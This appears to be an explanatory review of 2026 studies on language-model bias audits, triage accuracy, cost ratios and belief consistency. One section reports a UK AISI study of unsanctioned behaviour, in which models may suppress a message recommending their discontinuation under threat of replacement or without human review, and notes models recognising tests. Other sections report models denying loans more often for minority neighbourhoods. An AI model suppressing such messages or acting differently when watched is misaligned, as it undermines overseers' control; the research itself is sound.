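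Lukk proposed that much of the disagreement comes from the format of the question. When the 14 models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White ones. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones, with no clear difference between Black and White claimants. The gaps also grew when the comparison was less obvious. Nearly every model split the money equally when appeals differed only in the name, but the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the stories differed as well.

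### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal occurs outside charity. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three others (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). In each of the three fields, they submitted each of 12 applications under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The name was the only cue to identity. The models replied with only a number, and in the main runs all but Gemini had reasoning switched off, so most of these verdicts are close to intuitions.

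Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. Transparent ranking sets contained four copies of one application under names from different racial groups. In disguised sets, the applications also differed in quality, and rotation gave every group each quality level and list position equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran also built placebo sets, in which all four names came from the same group and the groups compared were fictitious. Any group effect in these sets would be a false positive produced by the design.

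Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, covering three fields, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. No contrast was significant after the correction. Their main test, chosen in advance, was whether the result for Black applicants in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

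A null result means little unless the experiment could have detected an effect. One check was to plant disparities of known size in the triage rankings and see whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities but may miss small ones, and the disparities in dispute are small.

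*Equivalence tests* do better. They check whether the data exclude an effect as large as some margin set beforehand, and here the margins were the effects Lukk had published. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, with a standard error of 0.023. The test uses the far end of the 90% interval:

0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.085

With unrounded inputs, the bound is 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090. So the rating advantage in hiring is probably smaller than in Lukk's charity appeals, but it may well exist, because its 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, narrowly excludes zero before correction.

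The first ranking data were too noisy for such a test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 12,000 more ranked positions in hiring, and disclosed that they did so after seeing the first estimate. This lowered the bound to 0.052 positions, below the margin of 0.067. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so its results don't rule out a penalty of the published size there.

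The ranking bound covers only the comparison between Black and White applicants. The published penalty of 0.067 was for Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no clear ranking effect for Black claimants. A small penalty for Asian applicants in side-by-side hiring therefore remains possible. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but both intervals included zero. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, but the study could not identify what.

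### What the format did

An application's position in the list had a clearer effect than any name. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero (−0.167 to 0.057), so the title's suggestion that the audit matters more than the applicant's identity is plausible but not established. The position effect was also a single check, outside the corrected set of 36.

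In the transparent sets, the models tied all four applicants every time. They also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties in the transparent sets need not mean that the models had recognised a bias test and were behaving well. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models did not split equally when appeals gave different causes for the need. A hobby is a better control than a cause, because a cause is a reason to prefer one claimant. When four applications are otherwise identical and ties are allowed, a tie is the right answer, and an auditor cannot learn from it how the model treats applicants who differ in more than these details.

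The models did recognise these sets as tests. When asked in a new conversation to pick the purpose of the request from a list, they chose a test of fairness for 100% of the transparent sets and 74% of the placebo sets. The placebo sets contained no demographic contrast, so the list itself evidently prompted that answer. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of transparent sets, 5% of placebo sets and 2% of disguised ones. Disguising an audit therefore seems to keep models from recognising it, at least judging by what they say without a list to choose from.

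One of the robustness checks almost produced a false finding. With the instructions reworded, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule for that check had put Black names on weaker applications more often than White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. A clinic testing a model could easily make the same mistake, for instance by describing elderly patients with one set of symptoms and young patients with another.

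### What a null on names does not exclude

Names are a weak signal of identity, and models may respond to other signals. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race by a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how much each cue shifted the answers compared with a request that had no cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but shifts from different kinds of cue correlated at only 0.66 within the same group. Names produced little or no average racial difference, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial difference depended on the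 cue.

A lender's model may receive information that tracks race even when it isn't given names. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) paired real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations with copies set in mostly White neighbourhoods of the same metropolitan area. The two applications in each of the 8,373 pairs had the same income, debts and loan. They differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, which the researchers matched to within 10%.

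Three of the four small open models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B with Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications against 34.0% of the matched copies, an odds ratio of about 2.3. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority one, which would leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

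Part of the effect could come from the remaining income difference, though a 20-point gap seems too large for that. The effect is compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's null result in lending, because the models were smaller and the prompt stated the minority share as a number. A bank that had tested its model only with names would not have found the effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is also based on 12 applications per field and on rankings that allowed ties. Reasoning might change the result too. When they turned on reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but they treat this finding as exploratory.

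### Twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used a larger design to study *unsanctioned behaviour*, in which a model acts on its own against norms or its users' intentions. In one of the 11 scenarios, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. The models could reason before acting, so the study measures what moves their verdicts and actions rather than their intuitions.

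The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic, because these change what a model pursuing goals of its own would stand to gain or lose:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model is under threat of replacement or restriction
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
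- whether its reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult humans, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. Crossing every value of every factor would take 7,372,800 combinations per scenario. The researchers instead drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others, so that the other factors roughly balance out when one compares two values of a single factor. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted this regression:

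P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

Each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value, and b is a baseline for each pairing of model and scenario.

Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, describes this as a rate 1.5 times as high, which is roughly right only when the behaviour is rare. The significant effects of these two factors were in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently, also had large effects. Whether the action would succeed made little difference, which is some evidence that the models don't weigh the consequences of misbehaving. However, the prompts mentioned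 this factor less prominently than the conflicts and threats.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit over one with no factors. If A is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B from the others alone and C from all twelve, then:

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

With invented values of 60, 50 and 100, the share is 110/200, or 55%. For the real models it was slightly above half, and mostly between 30% and 70%. The institute acknowledges that a different list of factors would have given a different split. The finding that both groups matter is therefore more reliable than the figure of one half.

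A factor's effect also does not show why a model acted as it did. In a scenario where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase, goal conflict had especially large effects on the Claude 4.5 models. They often failed to send the email because they asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned behaviour but is fairly innocent. These models also often remarked that they might be in a test, which makes their results harder to apply to ordinary use.

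The first drafts of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers rewrote them until some appeared. This risks circular analysis. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the adjustments were fitted to that exact text. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. A clinic runs the same risk if it collects messages its model got wrong and then edits them, since almost any edit will seem to help.

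### Splitting the variation between case, wording and chance

A regression on named factors leaves out everything the experimenter did not think to vary. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, take a broader approach and divide all the variation in a model's answers into three parts: differences between cases, differences between wordings of the same request, and differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. For a numerical answer v, the split is:

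Var(v) = Var(case averages) + mean Var(wording averages within a case) + mean Var(runs within a prompt)

Suppose a bank's model approves two loan applicants at these rates under two wordings of the bank's instructions (invented numbers):

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Applicant B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each applicant's average lies 0.3 from 0.5, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09, or 36% of the total. The average for each wording lies 0.1 from the applicant's own average, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4%. The remaining 60% comes from variation between repeated runs. Each combination of applicant and wording has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is its approval rate, and the average over the four combinations is 0.15. The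 model's decisions depend much more on the applicant than on the wording, but they vary so much between runs that a single run is a poor guide to what it would usually decide.

Variance makes little sense for categories with no natural order, so Kunievsky and Evans use entropy for these. The total entropy of the answers is the sum of the information the case gives about the answer, the information the wording adds once the case is known, and the entropy that remains. In the example, these make up 27.8%, 4.7% and 67.5% of the total.

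They applied this version to consumer credit. They generated 12 applicants and ten paraphrases of the bank's instructions, made by translating the text through other languages and back. Five open models then judged every combination 25 times on each of two tasks, approving a loan and rating its risk from 1 to 5, which gave 3,000 answers per model per task. For the two small Llama models, most of the variation in answers came from repeated runs of the same prompt. The answers of the two Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, depended much more on the applicant. Llama 70B also responded strongly to the applicant, but the wording of the instructions noticeably affected its answers, so some applicants' chances depended partly on how the bank had phrased its policy.

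Kunievsky and Evans suggest that wording can affect risk ratings more than approvals, since a small shift is enough to change a 3 to a 4. Any such difference may be partly a statistical artifact, because estimates of this kind of information from limited samples tend to be too high, and the overestimate tends to be larger with five possible answers than with two.

The shares also depend on the experimenter's choices. Twelve very different applicants will produce a larger case share than twelve similar ones, and a lower temperature shrinks the share due to repeated runs. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly. Two annotators checked paraphrases from the paper's main experiment, which used the same translation method on other questions. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other 91%. The wording share is an average over cases, so if ten of the twelve applicants are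 clear approvals or clear rejections, it can be small even when the phrasing decides the outcome for the other two.

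## Emergency triage: risk estimates and the costs a model assigns to errors

Three research teams have tested language models on the same set of written medical cases, and they explain the missed emergencies differently. One team raised safety concerns about the product it tested. Another attributed much of the result to the answer format. A third argued that the models could recognise the emergencies well enough, but that nobody had told them how bad it is to miss one.

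### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health advice service, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it two days later. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 conditions, which crossed four factors: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care, and an "anchor", such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. They collected one response per vignette in each condition, for a total of 960.

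The tool had to write a short explanation, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. The letters stood for staying at home (A), seeing a doctor within weeks (B), seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D). The tool ran on a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before it answers, so the results describe the verdicts it reached after reasoning, not its intuitions.

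Three doctors set the correct letter for each vignette. In half of the vignettes, which the researchers call edge cases, they accepted two neighbouring letters. The other half had a single correct answer, and the tool did worst at the two extremes:

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
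| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The widely reported figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from the last row. In 33 of 64 responses, the tool told an emergency patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the four vignettes cover only two conditions, an asthma attack that an inhaler has only partly relieved and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin). According to the supplement to the ChatGPT Health study, 28 of the 33 errors involved the asthma patient, whom the tool under-triaged in 13 of 16 responses with test findings and 15 of 16 without. For ketoacidosis, it under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 responses with test findings and none of the 16 without.

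So the 52% mostly reflects one asthma case that the tool handled badly. Its explanations for that case mentioned a warning sign, a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but the tool discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), the tool got all 128 responses right. Counting these would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates the real-world rate, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

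A reviewer made the related point in the study's published peer review that if race, sex and the other factors barely change the answer, 16 versions of a vignette are closer to one test repeated 16 times than to 16 separate tests.

### What the four factors did

Only the anchor had a statistically significant effect, and only in edge cases. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without an anchor and 32 of 240 with one. The odds ratio from these counts is (32/208) / (8/232), or about 4.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6, because their regression includes a separate baseline for each case. Their figure is the odds ratio within a given case, which is larger than the pooled ratio when cases differ a lot in how easily the recommendation shifts, as borderline and obvious cases do.

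According to the abstract, the effect comes from family or friends playing down symptoms. But some of the anchors were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 happened with no anchor. So there is good evidence that an outsider's opinion can move the advice in a borderline case, but much weaker evidence that it usually moves the advice in a dangerous direction. Of the 32 shifts with an anchor, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with an anchor (15 of 112 responses) than without one (20 of 112), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

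The tests of race, sex and obstacles to care found no significant effect, but they were not very sensitive. The tool under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients in these clear cases. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients. A 14-point gap would matter a great deal, so this result doesn't establish that the tool treats patients equally.

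Test findings had a larger effect than any of the four factors. They raised overall accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by stopping the tool from sending healthy people to a doctor. In the emergencies, under-triage was higher with findings than without (56.2% against 46.9%), but there were too few vignettes for the difference to mean much.

Including findings such as laboratory results also affected how often a crisis banner linking to a suicide-prevention line appeared. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. The effect was not consistent, since in another case the banner appeared more often with findings (16 of 16) than without (7 of 16). The banner is a feature of the platform,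 and its failures may come from a separate system rather than from the model's judgement of the patient.

The tool's stated confidence would not have helped anyone spot these errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and within a given vignette it did not predict which answers were right.

### A letter or a sentence

In the standard prompt, the patient asks the tool to choose one letter, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. Few patients would give these instructions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they matter.

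Their first experiment used 17 new cases with similar diagnoses. They ran the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter answer and the other allowing free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could use free text. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Across all 17 cases, replacing the exam format with ordinary patient messages raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

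In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers interpreted this as evidence that natural conversation fixes the problem. They then ran the 60 original vignettes through six models, varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately, and the result reversed. The last column covers the four emergency vignettes that produced the 52% figure.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
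|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Both results can hold because a free-text answer must be converted to a letter before it can be scored. In the second experiment, two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also did this conversion. They chose the letter based on each reply's main recommendation and ignored any "if". For the ketoacidosis patient without test findings, the typical reply said that this looked like ketoacidosis. It advised him to check his glucose and ketones now and get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The scoring models often assigned this a C.

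C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and the scale has no letter for "today". In the rewritten free-text condition, every emergency reply scored below D received a C. When the same models had to pick a letter for the same message, they chose D in all 12 runs. The scorers therefore gave recommendations that fell between C and D the less urgent letter, while the models chose the more urgent one.

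The asthma case in the first experiment was written so that every model, answering in its own words, sent the patient straight to the emergency department. The scoring step therefore missed no emergency recommendations, and the errors came from forcing the models to answer with a letter. For the original asthma case without test findings, however, neither scorer gave a D to any of the 12 free-text replies to the rewritten message, and only 4 of the 12 letter answers in the original format were D. The text of the case also made a large difference to GPT-5.2's forced-letter answers, which recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 for the new asthma patient and 16 times out of 16 for the original one.

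The 6.4-point gain in the first experiment is also hard to interpret, because the comparison changed both the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the answer format. The asthma comparison kept the content fixed, so it is good evidence for that one case. The experiments suggest that the answer format can help or hurt, depending on the case and the model. A separate study of open models' activations found that format affects how the model produces its answer rather than how it reads the case.

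These experiments cannot show how much of the change was in the advice and how much in the scoring, because the models wrote a new reply for each format. They also tested general-purpose models rather than ChatGPT Health. The 16.7% is not directly comparable with the 52%, because the six models saw only the basic version of each vignette, with no anchor and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health made one error on those four versions.

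The correct answers are also disputable. A doctor who reviewed a sample of deliberately difficult replies rated 20 of 23 as safe, and often disagreed with the official letter. This was only one doctor and a small sample, but it suggests some measured errors are disagreements about urgency.

In about 60% of the free-text replies, the advice to go to the emergency department depended on information the model did not have, and 37% of the replies included a question for the patient. In ordinary use, the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a fair test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers, which neither their study nor the original study did.

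One of the smaller checks suggests that an anchor can matter even in a clear emergency. Two models received all 16 original versions of the ketoacidosis case without test findings. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without an anchor, but in only one of the eight with an anchor. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. With only one run per version, the exact counts may not hold up, but a drop from eight to one is too large to ignore.

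### From a cost ratio to a threshold

A model may under-triage because it underestimates the risk, or because it estimates the risk correctly and accepts too many missed emergencies. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tries to distinguish these two causes using the same vignettes.

The method starts from the *cost ratio*, r, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. Let an unnecessary referral cost 1, a missed emergency cost r, and a correct decision cost nothing. If the probability of an emergency is p, the expected costs are:

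cost of referring = (1 − p) × 1

cost of not referring = p × r

Referring is cheaper when p × r is greater than 1 − p. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (1 + r) > 1, so the decision-maker should refer when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

| Cost ratio r | Threshold 1 / (1 + r) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | An unnecessary referral is twice as bad as a missed emergency |
| 5 | 0.17 | A missed emergency is five times as bad |
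| 10 | 0.09 | A missed emergency is ten times as bad |

Suppose the clinic's model estimates a 12% chance that the man with the tight chest needs emergency care. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (r = 10), the expected loss is 1.2 for not referring him and 0.88 for referring him, so he should go. If r = 5 and his condition is the same, the expected loss for not referring him falls to 0.6, so he should wait for an appointment.

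The formula also shows that a model with a cost ratio of 10 that puts his risk at 10% can give the same forced answer as a model with a cost ratio of 1 that puts it at 60%.

### Working backwards to the ratio

The researchers recover r from a model's answers alone. In one conversation they give the model a case and ask only for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs. In another, they give it the same case and ask for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency room. They repeat this over many cases and fit a logistic model that predicts the decisions from the probabilities. With two options, such a model can take this form:

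P(refer) = σ(m × p − f × (1 − p))

Here m is the cost of a missed emergency, f is the cost of a false alarm, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Huang's formula for yes/no answers. The model is equally likely to refer or not when m × p = f × (1 − p), so the threshold is p = f / (m + f). The cost ratio is r = m / f.

For example, suppose the best fit is m = 24 and f = 6 (invented numbers). The threshold is then 6/30 = 0.2, and the ratio m/f is 4. A patient with a stated probability of 0.3 has a σ(7.2 − 4.2) = σ(3), or 95%, chance of referral, while a patient at 0.1 has a σ(−3), or 5%, chance. Doubling both costs would leave the threshold at 0.2 and only make the switch to referral sharper, so m and f are meaningful as costs only relative to each other.

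Recovering r does not require knowing which patients were emergencies, because the calculation compares the model only with itself. The researchers could therefore use all 1,248 versions of the cases, including the disputed ones. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three reasoning settings.

### How well the models ranked patients, and where they drew the line

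To measure how well the stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases, the researchers did need the doctors' answers. With high reasoning, the AUROCs on the main set of 576 cases were 0.95 to 0.99. The 64 emergencies in that set all come from the same four vignettes as before, so these scores mostly show that the models rank asthma attacks and ketoacidosis above the non-emergencies. The researchers also used a broader set, in which they counted a case as an emergency if doctors had accepted either C or D. It had 640 emergencies from 20 scenarios, and the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94. This is better evidence that the models can rank patients by urgency, although the labels are less certain.

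When the prompt didn't specify the costs of errors, the models used quite different thresholds for sending patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies in the main set and sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other models plotted beside GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates from 12% to 28%. The recovered cost ratios moderately to strongly favored avoiding missed emergencies, and they varied with both the model and its reasoning setting. A clinic that upgrades its model, or turns reasoning off to save money, may therefore unintentionally change how many emergencies it misses.

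The researchers then stated the costs in the prompt, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered r again from the new decisions. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it closely when they reasoned, but their r hardly changed with reasoning off or at its minimum. For the Claude models, r shifted in the right direction at every setting, but by less than the stated ratio required, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold itself, such as 0.09, worked about as well as stating the costs.

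The DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini results matter for anyone who relies on a model's intuition. When these models answer without reasoning, they seem to apply a built-in threshold that an instruction barely changes. Reasoning allows the instruction to affect their answers.

### What a threshold does not explain

The researchers conclude that an implicit preference against referring patients explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. The comparison with the other models makes this doubtful for the four headline vignettes. Lowering the threshold for referral catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms, and the AUROC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. A model that is only reluctant to refer should be at the low end of this curve, catching few emergencies and causing very few false alarms. ChatGPT Health caught few emergencies but caused a moderate number of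 false alarms.

Suppose the scores of emergencies and non-emergencies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the model should then catch about 85% of emergencies. A threshold strict enough to catch only 48% would lower the false-alarm rate to about 1%, so no threshold on a curve like this gives both 48% and 10%. This calculation is rough, because the real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, particularly with only four emergency vignettes.

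The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and suggest that the tool may not have followed any single cost ratio. The gap was much smaller on the broader set of cases. They could not test the product itself, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its system prompt. As evidence that GPT-5-mini is a fair substitute, they report that its decisions matched the tool's published ones better than any other model's did.

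The answer format could explain some of the gap. ChatGPT Health chose among four lettered options, including the compromise "within 24–48 hours", while GPT-5-mini had to answer yes or no. Experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues make it plausible that the format would change answers in the asthma case, which accounted for most of the errors. Testing the same model with the same error costs in both formats would settle this, but nobody has done so.

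The prompts that stated how bad each error was also seem to have done more than lower the model's threshold for referral. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold alone would normally cause more unnecessary referrals. The instruction may have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own risk estimates.

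Most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model estimates a 5% risk for patients whose true risk is 25%. With a ratio of 10, its threshold is 9%, so it will send these patients home despite giving missed emergencies a heavy weight. A model's decisions can therefore be dangerous even when its recovered ratio looks cautious. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of locally reviewed cases instead of from the formula. This works for a miscalibrated model as long as it ranks patients well.

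### Whether the choices fit one set of costs

The cost ratio describes a model well only if one ratio fits most of its decisions. In the triage study, the recovered ratio and the stated probabilities generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) had examined the same question with harder decisions and older models. The models had to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, or the causes of fever and crying in children. Because they could defer as well as answer yes or no, the fit needed a third cost, for deferring.

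The table gives the share of decisions that matched the option with the lowest expected cost, given the model's stated probability and a set of costs. The first column uses costs the model described, and the other two use costs inferred from its choices. For the last column, the researchers also added to the prompt the probability the model had stated in another conversation.

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs inferred from choices | Inferred, with its own probability in the prompt |
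|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The scores in the middle column suggest that the models were fairly coherent, but a model can also score high by deferring on almost every patient, as happened in some settings. If a model always defers, its decisions fit any set of costs in which deferring has a low cost, regardless of how it assesses individual patients. This may be why the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions made by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

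The last column shows the effect of repeating a model's reported probability in the prompt. The models deferred less, the costs inferred from their choices changed substantially, and the match rose by as much as 25 points. These changes should have been small if the models were already basing their decisions on the probabilities they reported. It seems that the models can use a probability stated in the prompt but often decide some other way without it.

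This also weakens the separation of risk estimates from costs. The researchers gave the models the correct probability for each patient and calculated how much this should help if the costs stayed the same. The predicted gains had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains, compared with 0.75 when the researchers let the inferred costs change too. Telling a model the probability of an illness also appears to change how it trades off the errors.

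Prompts that stated the costs worked better. They usually moved the inferred ratios in the right direction, though some moved them too little and others too far. For GPT-5, the ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The stronger results in July came from mostly newer models making a simpler choice, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the models.

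### Whether a stated probability is a belief

All of this assumes that the number a model reports is the risk estimate behind its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out what must be true if that assumption holds. The argument applies to any decision-maker that roughly pursues some goal, so it doesn't require knowing the costs the model assigns to errors.

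One condition is that the stated probability must reflect all the information the model used to judge whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy (invented numbers). If 0.3 reflected all that information, about 30% of each group should turn out to have the disease. If instead 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%) have it, the diagnoses were based partly on information missing from the stated probability.

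The other condition is that the model should become more likely to diagnose illness as the probability it states rises. A model could meet the first condition by stating random probabilities and making random decisions, so a test needs both.

The study used the same four models and four medical areas as the May study. In all 16 combinations of model and area, the decisions contained some information about the patient that the stated probability did not, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 5% to 6% on average for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The second condition was met more often, with decisions clearly moving with the stated probability in nine combinations and against it in only one.

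A model could fail the first test and still have something like a belief. If it reports its estimate with random error, its decisions will contain information missing from any single report. In the May study, repeated reports for the same patient typically differed by about 0.1.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this error by treating the belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. For every case, they asked a model 16 questions, including a direct request for a probability, decisions with stated costs, and bets with equivalent odds. They then inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

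For the most capable models, one hidden number predicted the held-out answers well. It ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not help. For the best models, the probability they stated directly was enough to achieve over 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

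So asking a strong model for a probability seems a reasonable way to measure whatever its decisions have in common. A sceptic could reply that this common factor need not be a belief about the patient, since any system that responds to how ill someone sounds would give related answers to related questions. Smolin and Wilder accept that their evidence is about prediction and does not show what the common factor is.

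They also found a problem for studies that ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. For each case, they had the model write five pieces of reasoning and collected several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A model that reasons afresh in each conversation may therefore report one estimate and base its decision on another.

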